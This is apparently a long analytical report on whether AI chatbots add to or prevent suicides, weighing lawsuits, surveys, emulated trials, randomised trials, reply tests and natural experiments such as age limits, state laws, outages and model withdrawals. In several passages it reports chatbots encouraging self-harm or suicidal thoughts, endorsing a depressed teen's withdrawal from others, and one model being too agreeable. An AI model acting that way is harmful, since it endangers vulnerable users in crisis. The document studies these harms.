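Requiring a relative risk above 2 has a serious defect when a product may both harm and help. In the second row, 60 of the 100 families lost someone who would otherwise have lived, but the relative risk is exactly 2, so a court with that requirement would reject all 100 claims. The chatbot also saved ten other people, which lowers the relative risk and so weakens every bereaved family's case.

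Greenland and Robins also raised an objection about timing. If a chatbot only hastens deaths that would have happened anyway within the period studied, the relative risk is 1 and the formula gives a probability of zero, even if the chatbot hastened every death. Courts generally treat hastening a death as causing it. Greenland and Robins therefore argued that the formula can understate the probability of causation, and that counts of deaths alone cannot show by how much.

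Both objections assume that the relative risk is accurate. If distress leads people to use chatbots (reverse causation), users could have three times the suicide risk of other people even if chatbots had no effect. The formula would then give 67% when the true probability was zero. A reliable relative risk would have to come from hospital records, surveys or other studies that compare users with equally distressed non-users. Even then it would be an average, and a jury would have good reason to go below it for a person who had used the chatbot for homework, or above it for one who had received months of encouragement to die.

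An English coroner can find that something contributed to a death without deciding whether the person would have lived without it. In *Leo Barber*, Gritt (2025), a London coroner, reported to Google on a child's death that involved a website rather than a chatbot. He concluded that the website had probably reinforced the boy's decision to end his life and so "contributed to causing his death", according to the copy on InquestIQ. Because a website can reinforce a decision already made without changing the outcome, this finding does not show that the boy would otherwise have lived. Gritt also noted that police could examine the boy's online activity only because his parents could supply what they believed were his usernames and passwords. Without them, the coroner would have known far less about the website's influence.

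### Earlier warning signs

OpenAI's defence in the Raine case is one version of a broader argument that, if someone was already in danger, the chatbot probably made that danger visible rather than caused it. The law professor Jess Miers points out that across the current lawsuits, users showed warning signs before they used a chatbot. Miers (2026), in *We Need A More Serious Discussion About Suicide And AI Chatbots*, argues that news coverage concentrates on the conversations and neglects both those signs and why nobody acted on them.

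The usual reply is that a chatbot can help cause the death of someone who was already vulnerable. Many people who died by household gas were presumably already in despair, yet removing the gas seems to have prevented most of those deaths in England and Wales. Similarly, a defendant who injures an unusually fragile person is generally legally liable for the full injury, even if a stronger person would have escaped it. A warning sign may also strengthen the case that a company was negligent, because if a user disclosed a plan, the company could have foreseen the danger.

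Whether warning signs make it less likely that a particular death was additional depends on how a chatbot affects risk. Suppose that without a chatbot, 100 in every 100,000 people with earlier warning signs would die in a year, compared with 10 in every 100,000 people without them. If harmful replies raise everyone's risk by half, they add 50 deaths per 100,000 in the first group and five in the second. A third of the deaths in each group are then additional, so warning signs make no difference. If the replies instead add 10 deaths per 100,000 in each group, 9% of the deaths in the first group are additional (10 of 110), compared with 50% in the second (10 of 20). In that case, warning signs do make it less likely that a death was additional, which supports Miers's point.

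The first pattern seems closer to the truth, since a reply that endorses suicide is unlikely to endanger someone who has never considered it. Such a reply may have the most influence on people who are undecided, and less on those who have firmly decided. If so, the most informative evidence in a chat log is whether the person was still undecided and how the chatbot responded to that indecision, rather than whether the person had been suicidal before.

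Techdirt goes further than Miers, arguing that experts understand suicide too poorly for anyone to blame a chatbot. It accepts that a chatbot could make a crisis worse, but says there is no evidence that a person's hopelessness would have lifted without one. That is usually correct for an individual death, but there is such evidence for people in crisis as a group. Severe suicidal states often ease within hours, and most people who survive an attempt do not go on to die by suicide. If psychiatrists cannot predict which of their patients will die by suicide, a company cannot be sure either that a particular user would have died without its product.

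## Studies of people who use chatbots

Court files and news reports rarely cover people who used a chatbot and came to no harm. Researchers have begun to study wider groups of users through psychiatric records, surveys and experiments, and some of these studies have a comparison group. But because suicide is rare, most of the studies measure depression or loneliness, or collect users' accounts of what a chatbot told them.

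### Reports of harm from patients and teenagers

In Denmark, Olsen, Reinecke-Tellefsen and Østergaard searched the records of nearly 54,000 people who had contact with one region's psychiatric services between September 2022 and June 2025. They looked for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and common misspellings in more than ten million clinical notes, and found 181 notes about 126 patients (Petrova, *AI and mental health*, 2026). They judged that chatbots might have harmed 38 of these patients. Eleven cases involved delusions, six involved suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and five involved eating disorders. Another 32 patients had used chatbots in ways that might help, such as learning about their symptoms, talking through problems or easing loneliness, and 20 had used them for practical tasks.

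The records don't establish that chatbots harm psychiatric patients slightly more often than they help them. Only 0.2% of the patients had a note that mentioned a chatbot, and far more must have used one. Clinicians did not routinely ask about chatbots, so the subject came up only if a patient raised it or a clinician thought it mattered. A delusion about a chatbot is probably more likely to come up in an appointment than a comforting conversation with one. In Aarhus University's *New research*, Østergaard calls the 38 cases the tip of the iceberg. He is probably right, but the records must also miss many patients whom chatbots helped.

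The six cases involving suicidal thoughts or self-harm could include patients who had only asked a chatbot about methods. Someone already in crisis might ask a chatbot a question that, before chatbots, they would have typed into a search engine. The question is a sign of danger, but it doesn't show that the chatbot caused the crisis. The researchers accept that they don't know how any of these patients would have fared without a chatbot, so the records can't be used to separate additional harm from displaced harm.

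Teenagers' own reports are more alarming. Hinduja and Patchin surveyed 3,466 Americans aged 13 to 17 for a paper in the *Journal of Adolescence*. A Florida Atlantic University press release, *60% of U.S. Teens Have Tried AI Chatbots, 11.4% Use Them Daily*, calls the sample nationally representative. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health*, a review by Nagata, Hur and colleagues (2026), reports that 14.7% said a chatbot had encouraged them to harm themselves, and 13.0% said one had encouraged suicidal thoughts.

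Accounts of the survey differ on whether these are percentages of all the teenagers or only of the 60.2% who had used a chatbot. Gallagher (2026), in *Setting Boundaries for AI Companions*, writes that 47.1% of users reported some harm, while the university's release describes that figure both as a share of users and as a share of all the teenagers. If 14.7% of users reported encouragement to self-harm, that is about 310 teenagers, or 9% of the sample. If 14.7% of all the teenagers did, it is about 510, or nearly a quarter of users. The lower number is more plausible, since teenagers who had never used a chatbot had nothing to report.

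Even 9% is very high, and the pattern of answers gives some reason to doubt it. Thirteen-year-olds reported more harm than older teenagers, boys reported many of the harms more often than girls, and heterosexual teenagers reported more than others, which the researchers found counterintuitive. Some teenagers may have answered carelessly or as a joke, a familiar problem in surveys of this age group. When most people truthfully answer no, a few false yeses can greatly inflate the result.

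Teenagers may also have meant different things by "encouraged". Most users said they used chatbots for entertainment, so some may have been describing a character in a dark story, and others a reply that urged them to hurt themselves while they were in distress. The percentages don't show how many of them went on to harm themselves, or how many had already done so. A teenager who never mentions self-harm is unlikely to get a reply about it, so those who reported encouragement would probably have higher rates of self-harm than their classmates even if the replies had no effect.

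### Whether distress or chatbot use comes first

Reverse causation, in which distress leads people to use chatbots, can affect any study that compares users with non-users at a single point in time.

The largest such study is probably *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults* (Perlis, Gunning and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 20,847 people in spring 2025. Respondents completed the PHQ-9, which scores depression from 0 to 27. After adjustment for age, income and other characteristics, people who used AI every day scored 1.08 points higher than people who never used it, and people who used it several times a day scored 0.86 points higher than people who never used it. If AI use were causing depression, the heaviest users would normally score highest, but the two estimates are too close to show that they don't. Personal use was clearly linked to depression, while use for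 work or school was not. Perlis and colleagues say their results are equally consistent with AI use causing depression, depression leading to AI use, and neither causing the other.

A link with one kind of use can also mislead. *Beyond Frequency*, a 2026 study of Chinese university students, found no link between depression and how often students used AI. Students who used it for companionship had slightly more symptoms of depression, but the link with using it for writing or programming was a little stronger. Debugging code with AI is unlikely to be more harmful than relying on it for company, so correlations this small may reflect which students choose which uses.

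Following the same people over time can show which change came first. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for 12 months. When loneliness was measured with a single question about emotional isolation, using chatbots more predicted greater loneliness. With a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more, but using chatbots more did not predict a significant loss of connection. The researchers suggest that lonely people may turn to chatbots and become lonelier as a result, but they warn against strong conclusions because the analyses were exploratory.

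If causation does run both ways, a simple comparison of users with non-users would exaggerate the harm, though some of it would be real. Suppose that on some scale of loneliness, people who take up chatbots start at 10 and others start at 6, and that using a chatbot raises loneliness by 1. In a later survey, users would score 11 and non-users 6, but chatbots would have caused only 1 point of that 5-point gap.

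Knowing the order of events doesn't establish the cause. A break-up might lead someone to start talking to a chatbot within days and leave them lonely for months. The chatbot use would come before much of the loneliness without causing it.

Among adolescents, the evidence points mainly towards reverse causation. Nagata and colleagues reviewed the research and found more consistent evidence that symptoms come before heavy use than that heavy use comes before worsening symptoms. One study they describe followed Chinese teenagers over time and found that anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on AI, but dependence did not predict later anxiety or depression. Suicidal thoughts may also tend to come before heavy use rather than after it.

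### An observational study that imitates a trial

A randomised trial avoids reverse causation by assigning people to groups by chance, so that distressed people are equally likely to end up in each. Researchers who cannot run such a trial can try to imitate one with existing data, a method called target trial emulation. They first describe the trial they would have run, including who could enter, which groups it would compare, when it would start and what it would measure. Then they find people in the data who fit the description and group them by what they were doing at the start. Finally, they adjust for differences between the groups, often by giving some people more weight than others.

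Suppose 60 of 100 frequent AI users are depressed at the start, compared with 20 of 100 other people. Researchers can count each depressed person in the second group as three people and each of the others as half a person. That gives 60 depressed people and 40 others, the same mix as among the frequent users. If the frequent users are more depressed than the weighted group six months later, the difference at the start cannot explain it. But weighting balances only what the researchers measured, unlike random assignment, which tends to balance unmeasured differences too.

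*Emulated trial of artificial intelligence use and subsequent depressive outcomes* (Perlis, Gunning and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to US survey data from June 2024 to January 2025. Of 19,099 adults, 2,862 used AI several times a week or more, and only 3,109 (16.3%) answered the follow-up survey. Depression scores were 0.18 points lower among frequent users than among others, with a 95% interval from 0.94 lower to 0.59 higher.

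For ordinary depression, the upper limit of 0.59 is well below the gap of about one point between daily users and non-users in the larger survey, which suggests that AI use did not cause most of that gap. The comparison is inexact because the two studies grouped users differently. The researchers think that differences between users and non-users may have produced the earlier association. HMP Global Learning Network's *US Study Finds No Link Between AI Use and Depression* quotes them as acknowledging that their method "cannot rule out substantial effects in a very small subset of individuals".

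That subset could be large enough to matter. If AI raised the depression scores of 3% of frequent users by 10 points, a severe deterioration, and had no effect on the rest, the average would rise by only 0.3 points, well within the interval. About 470 frequent users answered the follow-up survey, assuming they responded at the same rate as everyone else, and 3% of 470 is 14 people. Perlis and colleagues looked for subgroups in which the effect differed and found no significant evidence of any, but such a search could easily miss 14 people, especially if they had little else in common.

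The low follow-up rate is a more serious problem for studying suicidal crises. Weighting can correct for missing people if they resemble those who returned and had similar characteristics at the start, but not if they failed to return because they had become worse. Someone who died between the two surveys would appear in the data only as a person who did not answer. Even with complete follow-up, one would expect only one or two suicides among 19,099 American adults in under seven months, far too few to compare users with non-users.

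The study also counted any use of generative AI, whether for work, school or personal reasons. Someone who drafted emails with it four times a week counted as a frequent user, but someone who had one long conversation about suicide a week did not. The data end in January 2025, before the update that OpenAI admitted had made ChatGPT too agreeable. So the study provides fairly good evidence that using AI often did not make most American adults more depressed at the time, but almost none about what happens when a suicidal person confides in a chatbot.

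### Randomised trials

Trials have mostly tested chatbots as a treatment. *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, Novak and colleagues, 2026) is unusual in also including a general chatbot. The study randomly assigned 185 adults to a therapy chatbot, ChatGPT or a group that only completed assessments. This pilot study could easily miss a small effect on mood because it split so few people between three groups.

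*Effectiveness of AI-based conversational and socially assistive agents in older adults*, a review of trials, found a small benefit. Across seven trials with 533 participants, depression was 0.25 standard deviations lower with the AI systems than without them (95% interval 0.02 to 0.48). That would be about 1.7 points in Perlis and colleagues' large survey, where scores had a standard deviation of 6.7 points. But the interval nearly reaches zero, and the review found no significant effect on loneliness. The review also covered socially assistive agents, so the benefit may not come from conversation alone.

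This kind of research can reveal little about deaths, as two other small, short trials show. *Increasing engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy (CBT) using generative AI* assigned 540 American adults with elevated anxiety or depression to a therapy app or digital workbooks for six weeks. *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health* compared generative AI and scripted versions of the therapy chatbot Woebot among 160 adults for two weeks, with no later follow-up.

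Participants in the larger trial were observed for a combined total of about 62 years. At a rate of one suicide per 10,000 people a year, the expected number of deaths would be 0.006, and even at 50 times that rate it would be only about 0.3. Trials can instead measure suicidal thoughts and self-harm, which are much more common, and the larger trial included adverse events among its secondary outcomes. Depression scores cannot substitute for measures of suicidal thoughts or self-harm, because a chatbot could improve the average participant's mood and still make a few people more suicidal.

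The participants also differ from the people in the best-known court cases and inquests. All three trials enrolled only adults, while Sewell Setzer, Adam Raine and Luca Walker were under 18. For safety, trials of depression treatments often exclude people at immediate risk of suicide. Trials that do so provide little evidence about the people whose survival a chatbot's reply is most likely to affect.

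Trial participants also receive more supervision than ordinary users. *User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot* describes a small study of another therapeutic chatbot, in which 8% of participants triggered an automatic safety alert. Staff reviewed every alert within two hours and decided nobody needed contacting. The participants' symptoms improved, and the predicted improvements were largest for those who started with the worst symptoms. But the study had no control group, so many of them might have improved anyway.

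In trials of general chatbots, researchers also can't easily stop the control group from using ChatGPT at home. If half the control group uses it as much as the treatment group does, the difference between the groups will be only about half of any effect, good or bad. A trial that found no difference would then be weak evidence that the chatbot was harmless.

### Users who say a chatbot saved them

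The best-known evidence that chatbots prevent deaths comes from an older survey of about 1,000 users of Replika, a companion chatbot. Thirty of them said it had stopped them from taking their own lives. *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk*, a 2026 research agenda, notes that a small proportion of users have reported this, but warns that finding a chatbot helpful does not establish that it is safe.

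Replika cannot have saved the lives of all 30 people. At one suicide per 10,000 people a year, 30 deaths among 1,000 people would be 300 times the usual number for a year. Users of a companion chatbot may be at much higher risk than the general population, but hardly by that much. Most of the 30 would probably have lived without Replika, because the crisis would have passed, someone else would have helped or they would have survived an attempt. If there are 10 to 25 attempts for every suicide, 30 attempts would normally result in one to three deaths.

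The survey could not include anyone who had died, and it may have missed people whom the chatbot made worse, because they may have stopped using it. It also had no comparison group. Some of the self-harm that Replika seemed to prevent might have been prevented anyway, since someone who calmed down while talking to it might otherwise have called a friend or a crisis line. A user who believes that a chatbot saved her life may well be right, as may a parent who believes that one caused a child's death, but neither can observe what would have happened without the chatbot.

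Still, chatbots have probably prevented some deaths. If even one of the 30 would otherwise have died, and the respondents are typical of people who use companion chatbots, the benefit would be large across millions of users. The survey cannot show whether this benefit is larger than the harm, because people who had died could not be asked an equivalent question.

### Whether chatbots replace human help

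A chatbot can also add harm without saying anything dangerous, if a person confides in it instead of someone who would have intervened. Sophie Rottenberg's mother believes this happened to her daughter. Nagata and colleagues describe a simulation in which 90% of companion and emotional support chatbots endorsed a fictional depressed teenager's plan to withdraw from other people. The simulation did not test whether real teenagers withdraw after receiving such a reply.

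*AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2026) gives the best available figures on how often young people turn to chatbots. In November 2025, the research organisation RAND invited 1,727 people aged 12 to 21 to take part in a survey, and 1,009 responded. Of the respondents, 19.2% had asked a chatbot for advice when they felt sad, angry, nervous or stressed, up from 13.1% in a survey the year before that used slightly different wording. More than nine in ten of those who had asked found the advice at least somewhat helpful. The rate was higher in Hinduja and Patchin's survey, where 49.2% of chatbot users, or about 30% of all the teenagers, had sought emotional or mental health support. RAND's estimate is probably more reliable because RAND recruits its panel from random samples of US addresses, but the two surveys asked different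 questions.

Of the young people who had asked a chatbot for advice, 63.3% had told nobody that they used one. This suggests that parents and doctors often don't know a chatbot is giving advice, and so have no chance to correct it. The young people may still have told someone about their distress, because the question was only about their use of chatbots, and most of the conversations may not have been about suicide.

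Based on the percentages that McBain and colleagues report, about 30% of young people who had sought a chatbot's advice had talked to a doctor about their mental health in the previous six months, compared with about 19% of those who had not. If chatbots simply replaced professional help, the first figure should be the lower one. But distressed young people are more likely both to ask a chatbot and to see a doctor, so the difference could hide some replacement. The table shows an invented example in which chatbots keep some distressed people from seeing a doctor, yet the totals match the survey.

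| Group | 100 chatbot users | 100 other people |
|---|---|---|
| Distressed | 80 people, 28 saw a doctor (35%) | 30 people, 12 saw a doctor (40%) |
| Not distressed | 20 people, 2 saw a doctor (10%) | 70 people, 7 saw a doctor (10%) |
| Everyone | 30 saw a doctor (30%) | 19 saw a doctor (19%) |

In the example, distressed people are less likely to see a doctor if they use a chatbot, but users as a group are more likely to see one than non-users, because a much larger share of them are distressed. To find out whether this is happening, researchers would need to know how distressed people were before they began using a chatbot. Respondents answered the survey only once, and it had no questions about diagnoses.

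In a smaller study, *Seeking Help from Chatbots for Suicide Thoughts*, Heo, McBride and colleagues (2026) asked 58 people with significant depression or anxiety whom they would turn to if they were thinking of suicide. The participants were less willing to turn to a chatbot than to friends and family or to professionals. Those who were more willing to use a chatbot also tended to be more willing to use anonymous online sources, but they were not clearly more or less willing to ask people they knew or professionals.

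This is some evidence for source substitution. If the people who would confide in a chatbot are mostly those who would otherwise go to a forum, the chatbot is replacing the forum more than it replaces a friend or therapist. But after adjustment for people's general willingness to seek help, those more inclined to use a chatbot were less inclined to reach out to friends, though more inclined to turn to a partner. With only 58 participants and many comparisons, either link could be due to chance. The study also measured intentions, and people in a crisis may not do what they said they would on a questionnaire.

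*AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* points out that using a chatbot might delay professional help. A delay of a few weeks might matter little to someone with mild anxiety but a great deal to someone with a plan to die. Surveys that ask whether people have ever used a chatbot, or have seen a doctor in the past six months, cannot detect such a delay.

### Why tests of chatbot answers do not count deaths

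In much of the research on chatbots and suicide, researchers send questions to a chatbot themselves and judge its replies, without studying any users. This measures a hazard, meaning something that could cause harm under the wrong conditions. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots*, which covers 119 articles, reports that such studies have found chatbots' replies to mental health questions inappropriate by clinical standards.

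*Suicide-Related Responses from AI Chatbots through Consumer-Facing Interfaces and APIs* (Cantor, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of five widely used AI models in February and March 2026. The researchers sent each model 30 questions about suicide, which clinicians had sorted into five levels of risk. They asked each question 100 times through the company's public app and 100 times through its API, and collected 30,000 replies in total. In the apps, 62.2% of all replies answered the question directly, compared with 4.6% of replies to the highest-risk questions. A direct answer to a low-risk question may be appropriate, so the 62.2% figure doesn't measure danger. Results for the same model also differed greatly between the app and the API, so a good result for one company's app doesn't show that other products built on the same model are safe.

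Estimating deaths from these percentages requires several more numbers, which Cantor and colleagues did not set out to measure. If 1,000 people in crisis each asked one of the highest-risk questions in a public app, 46 of them would get a direct answer at a rate of 4.6%. If 90% of those 46 would have found the same information elsewhere, the chatbot would have given about five people information they would not otherwise have had. How many of the five would die as a result depends on whether they would have used another method, how long the crisis lasts and whether anyone intervenes.

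The tests also miss harms that build up gradually. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, a 2026 article on chatbot safety, argues that risk develops over days or weeks of conversation. A test that scores single replies could pass a chatbot that becomes steadily more likely to agree that a person's life is hopeless. That encouragement might cause additional deaths even if the chatbot never gave information about methods.

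A reply can be inadequate even when it contains nothing dangerous. *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026) reports recent research which found that chatbots recognised distress well but often failed to refer users to help. *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?*, a review of 11 studies, found that chatbots agreed adequately with experts at the highest and lowest levels of suicide risk but consistently failed to distinguish the levels in between. People at those middle levels may include many of the undecided, whom a reply is most likely to influence.

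The remaining 954 people in the example got a refusal, a referral or a general reply about safety. Some may have called a crisis line because of it, and others may have closed the app and searched elsewhere. A chatbot that refused to discuss suicide at all would give no direct answers and so get the best possible score on this measure, although some people it turned away might then tell nobody.

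## Which study designs could tell added harm from displaced harm

A study of chatbots must meet four requirements to separate added harm from displaced harm. It must count suicides by every method, since a change in one method may only mean that people switched. It must last long enough to show whether deaths simply came earlier or later. It must account for reverse causation, since distress may lead people to use chatbots. And it must compare chatbots with the search engines, forums and people that users would otherwise have turned to. No chatbot study so far meets all four requirements. Even Perlis and colleagues' emulated trial, which addressed reverse causation, measured depression rather than suicide.

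### National trends

In *What If AI Chatbots Are Saving Lives?*, Omary and Huddleston (2026) used the national suicide rate to argue against a US Senate bill that would bar minors from companion chatbots. Writing in May for the libertarian think tank the Cato Institute, they pointed out that the rate began to rise around 2000, long before chatbots. It then levelled off and fell slightly after 2018, while generative AI reached nearly every teenager. If chatbots were an important cause of adolescent suicide, they wrote, "the curves should have moved together".

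Most of that plateau came too early for chatbots to have affected it, so only the rates since 2023 are informative about their effect. Garnett and Zehner (2025), in *Changes in Suicide Rates in the United States From 2022 to 2023*, found no significant change in the rate between 2018 (14.2 per 100,000) and 2023 (14.1). OpenAI didn't release ChatGPT until November 2022, and a year later it had about 100 million weekly users, compared with the 900 million NPR reported more recently.

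A small effect would not show up in those rates. About 49,000 Americans die by suicide each year, so a 1% effect would be some 490 deaths. The total rose by almost 1,300 in a single year, from 48,183 in 2021 (Kekatos 2023, *Number of suicides in the US in 2022 reaches record level*) to a peak of 49,476 in 2022 (KFF, *Suicide Deaths*). It fell by roughly 500 between 2023 and 2024, and experts told Newsday that it was hard to know why. In 2025 it fell by only 35, to a provisional 48,789 (Ahmad, Cisewski and Anderson 2026, *Mortality in the United States*). But even if nobody's risk changed, chance alone could make two successive years differ by about 610 deaths.

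A flat curve therefore rules out only large effects. The size of effect it can rule out depends on how many of the people who die had confided in a chatbot. If a tenth had, a chatbot that raised their risk by 10% would add about 1% to the national total, and one that raised it by 50% would add only 5%, or about 2,450 deaths a year.

Even a 5% rise in suicides could go unnoticed if something else was lowering the rate. In July 2022, four months before ChatGPT's release, the US crisis line switched to the number 988. HealthDay's *Launch of 988 Lifeline Tied to Drop in Suicides* (2026) describes a study by Vishal Patel and colleagues, who used quarterly deaths from 1999 to 2024 to compare suicides at ages 15 to 34 with the number expected without the change. Scientific American's *Young adult suicide rates dropped after U.S. launched 988 hotline* reports over 4,300 fewer deaths than expected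 by the end of 2024, a drop of 11%. If chatbots had raised deaths at these ages by 5%, everything else would have had to lower them by about 15% to produce the same drop. That is plausible, since deaths fell by 18% in the ten states where use of the crisis line grew most. But chatbots could also have contributed to the 11% drop by preventing some suicides. ChatGPT and the 988 number arrived too close together for national death counts to separate their effects.

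Omary and Huddleston's Cato argument would point the other way, making chatbots look harmful, if the outcome were emergency visits for suspected suicide attempts. Singichetti, Cammack and colleagues, in *Emergency Department Visits for Suspected Suicide Attempts*, found that among Americans aged 12 to 17, these visits fell from 99.6 per 10,000 emergency visits in 2021 to 73.3 in 2024, then rose to 78.9 in 2025. Most of that 8% rise came from a drop in teenagers' emergency visits for all reasons, and the number of visits for suspected attempts rose by only 2%. Over roughly the same last year, the share of young people in RAND's surveys who had asked a chatbot for emotional advice also rose, from 13.1% to 19.2%.

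Suicide rates also change for reasons unrelated to chatbots. University of Utah Health's *Landmark study reveals century-long cycles* (2026) describes decades-long cycles in US suicide since 1900, and a rise among young people that has lasted more than half a century. An overall rate can also combine different trends among subgroups. The Jed Foundation's *New CDC Data Show Youth Suicide Rates Are Declining* attributes the fall at ages 10 to 24 between 2021 and 2024 largely to boys and young men, while the rate among girls did not change significantly.

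Omary and Huddleston also suggest that for each suicide or case of psychosis linked to AI there may be "dozens of unobserved positive outcomes". If those included many prevented deaths, the national total should have fallen, unless added deaths offset them. The total would stay flat if chatbots added 1,000 deaths a year and prevented 1,000 others, just as it would if they had no effect.

### Age limits and state laws

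A natural experiment needs a change that users' own distress did not cause, and companies and governments have made several such changes. Restrictions are especially useful because some people who lose a chatbot will turn to a search engine, a forum or another chatbot, and any harm that follows is still counted. The result therefore shows how much harm the chatbot added compared with what people use instead. The difficulty is working out what else changed at the same time.

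An interrupted time series compares what follows a change with the earlier trend, so the change must have a clear date. Chatbot use spread too gradually to have one, but new safeguards have launch dates. However, several came close together. OpenAI released parental controls for ChatGPT worldwide in late September 2025, with alerts to parents when a teenager writes about suicide, according to MindSite News' *Safety Controls Added to ChatGPT Following Teen's Suicide*. New York's law on companion chatbots took effect on 5 November, Character.AI ended open-ended chats for minors by 25 November, and California's law followed on 1 January 2026. Monthly death counts could not separate the effects of four changes made in little more than three months. OpenAI also made its change everywhere at once, so there is no country without it to compare against.

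Character.AI's limit allows a comparison by age, because 17-year-olds lost open-ended chats while 18-year-olds kept them. People also tend to finish school, leave home and move from child to adult mental health care around 18, so researchers would check whether the gap in suicide rates between the two ages changed after the limit. Suppose the rates were 10 per 100,000 at age 17 and 13 at age 18 before the limit, and 9 and 13 after it. The gap would have grown from 3 to 4, so the limit would appear to have prevented 1 death per 100,000 17-year-olds.

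Other things changed for minors in the same weeks. *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits* (Nolan, 2025) reported that the company was introducing a new age-checking system. eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, also lists a two-hour daily limit for teenagers. ChatGPT's parental controls, which had begun two months earlier, also apply only to under-18s.

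Many minors may have kept their access. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation (2026)*, a study of young Character.AI users, describes weak enforcement that made it easy to sign up with a false age. If 30% of 17-year-old users stayed on by claiming to be adults and another 30% moved to a similar chatbot, a true 20% effect of losing access would appear as 8%. Time displacement is also a problem for this comparison, because the most similar people are those just under and just over 18, and someone two weeks short of turning 18 loses access for only two weeks.

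There are also too few deaths to reliably tell a 20% reduction from chance. Character.AI had about 20 million monthly users, and fewer than 10% said they were under 18, according to *After teen death lawsuits, Character.AI will restrict chats for under-18 users*. If 2 million were minors, a third of them were 17, and the suicide rate among those 17-year-olds was 10 per 100,000, about 67 would die by suicide in a year, spread over many countries. A 20% reduction would be 13 deaths. Chance alone could give one group of this size 29% fewer deaths than another, or 40% more.

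Losing a chatbot is also different from never having had one. In *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), some teenagers describe age restrictions as taking away a way to cope, and users asked for time to adjust and for alternatives. If self-harm rises after such a limit, the chatbot might have been protecting people, or the company might have removed it too abruptly.

State chatbot laws allow a longer comparison because they start at different times. Researchers could compare the change in each state's suicide rate after its law takes effect with the change over the same months in states without one. Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026) describes New York's law, which requires companies to detect suicidal thoughts and refer users to crisis services. Oregon's and Washington's laws take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *The Rest of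 the West*. In *Chatbot laws coming to a state near you*, Eichen and Leong (2026) counted 11 states with chatbot laws by June 2026 and found the laws broadly similar, which makes it easier to combine results from different states.

Comparing states works only if companies treat them differently. If a company follows California's rules everywhere because that is simpler, people in every other state get the same safeguards, and an effective law will seem to have done nothing. The laws in some comparison states are also changing. The ABA Journal reports that Texas has banned the use of AI to encourage self-harm, that New Hampshire has passed a related law to protect children, and that President Trump ordered action against state AI laws in December 2025. States that regulate chatbots may also spend more on crisis services. The legal differences between states may not last, either. *Senate AI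 bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that would override state AI laws.

A single state is also too small to detect the law's effect. Suppose a tenth of the roughly 4,000 people who die by suicide in California each year had confided in a chatbot, and the law would cut their risk by 10%. The law would prevent 40 deaths a year, but chance alone can move the state's total by about 175 from one year to the next.

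### Outages, Italy's block and withdrawn models

A chatbot outage cuts people off without warning, for reasons unrelated to how they feel. Outages are also common. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025) reports that incidents affecting Microsoft's generative AI services rose nearly tenfold after GPT-4's release in March 2023, though most had a low impact. Suicidal crises often last only hours, so an outage of a few hours could affect whether someone self-harms.

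The effect would be hard to find in national data. If, again, a tenth of the people who die would have used the chatbot in their crisis, and losing it changes their risk by 20%, total suicides would change by 2% during an outage. To have an 80% chance of detecting that change, researchers would need about 19,600 deaths during outages. The United States has five or six suicides an hour, so they would need about 3,500 hours of complete outage, or almost five months. The hospitals in Singichetti and colleagues' data record about 19 suspected attempts an hour, so detecting a 2% change in attempts would take about 43 days of outage.

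Chatbot outages may coincide with unusually high demand or failures of other online services, and many users would switch to a different chatbot. Deaths that seem to have been prevented during an outage might only be delayed until the following week, so researchers would need to keep counting after it ends. Nobody seems to have used outages to study self-harm, though *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026) studied how losing access affected office workers.

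A longer interruption occurred in Italy, where the data protection authority blocked ChatGPT on 1 April 2023 over privacy concerns and lifted the block late that month. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, compared programmers in Italy with programmers in Austria, France and Spain. In the first two working days, less experienced programmers in Italy were about 10% more likely to produce any output. The effect then shrank, and there were signs that Italians were getting around the block with software that hides a user's location.

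The same comparison of countries could be made for suicides, but it would almost certainly find nothing. Italy has roughly 4,000 suicides a year, or about 300 in four weeks, and chance can move that number by 34 in either direction. Even if 5% of those people had been using ChatGPT and the block had saved all of them, only 15 fewer people would have died. People could still have used other chatbots during the block. ChatGPT was also only four months old and had far fewer users then, so a result from 2023 would reveal little about people who now confide in chatbots for months.

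A company that withdraws a model usually replaces it, so users lose one model and get another at the same time. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as the default in ChatGPT, then temporarily brought GPT-4o back for paying users after protests. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) dates GPT-4o's final withdrawal to February 2026. Users called the new models cold. In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026), a study of the protests, users describe losing GPT-4o as a bereavement. If self-harm rose after a withdrawal, the cause could be grief, worse replies from the new model or the loss of good support. If self-harm fell, the new model might be safer or people might be using it less.

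OpenAI's reversal created a useful comparison, because people who didn't pay lost GPT-4o for good in August while subscribers got it back for some months. Researchers could compare how self-harm changed in each group, which would cancel out stable differences between subscribers and other users, as in the South Carolina study of schoolmates. Only OpenAI knows who was in which group, so outside researchers have to rely on public posts, as *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025) does in a quasi-experiment with social media. This method can miss suicides, because people who die stop posting.

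### Randomised tests of safeguards

Random assignment would rule out reverse causation, but researchers could not ethically assign suicidal people to a chatbot expected to harm them. They can test only changes meant to protect users. One group would use the chatbot with all its existing safeguards, and the other would also get an addition, such as a direct connection to a crisis counsellor. Such a trial is justifiable only while experts are unsure whether the addition helps.

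In *AI and Suicide Prevention*, a paper for the nonprofit Partnership on AI, Saltz and Leibowicz (2026) warn that a chatbot that cuts off a conversation could abandon someone in a crisis, which might itself be harmful. An independent committee would therefore need to watch the results and stop the trial early if the new version did worse.

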